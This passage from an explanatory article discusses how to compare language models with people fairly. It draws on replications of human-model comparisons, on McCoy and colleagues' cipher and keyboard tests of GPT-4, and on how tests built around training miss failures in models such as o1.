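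The mistakes were also less specific to models than the original comparison suggested. People did worse on questions about kissing, hugging and greeting, which they often assume are mutual, and so did the weakest models, Bard and Gemini. The researchers also asked people to check longer answers that the models had written. The 840 answers included 191 that the original study had marked wrong but that at least 80% of the people checking each one judged right.

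A fair comparison may require giving the model something people already have. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to replace each letter in a sentence with its neighbour on a keyboard, and it never got a whole sentence right. The test seems unfair, because a person could look at a keyboard. The researchers then gave GPT-4 a list of every letter and its replacement. It got 12% of the sentences right and made far fewer mistakes per sentence, so the missing keyboard explained only part of the failure.

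Firestone's objection doesn't undermine the basic finding about ciphers. GPT-4 decoded shifts of 1 and 2 under the same conditions, so an unsuitable test format can't explain why it was so much better at one than the other. But McCoy and colleagues didn't test people on the ciphers, and they say that firm claims about how models differ from people would require this. They expect the choice of shift to affect people less, since someone who understands the method can use it with any shift.

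McCoy and colleagues do expect people to make some of the same mistakes. Earlier experiments found that people often read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as if it said "to the daughter". They think people decoding the sentence about the bridge might likewise write "own" instead of "owl". But it would be very surprising if people could decode shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2.

The objection is more serious for comparisons in which only the models took an adapted or altered test, as with many of the medical exams. Findings that include human results for the same items, such as GPT-4's failures on the simplest letter strings in altered alphabets, are less affected.

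### What a test built for models leaves out

McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which models would make mistakes. Jumbled sentences are rare in ordinary use, so a general collection of ciphers would probably miss the problem. GPT-4's score of 13% on jumbled sentences is therefore a poor measure of how often an ordinary user would see it fail.

A test of this kind does not replace an exam, because a model that decoded every cipher perfectly might still know no law. A law firm can learn from such a test that a model may change an unusual contract clause into a more familiar one, but the firm would have to test that on contracts.

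A test based on how a model was trained can only look for failures that someone has predicted from that training. McCoy and colleagues left out the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, because they thought next-word prediction was the larger influence. OpenAI then trained o1 to reason, and the large gaps between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared from its scores. Test designers have to keep up with how developers train models, and companies often don't publish the details.
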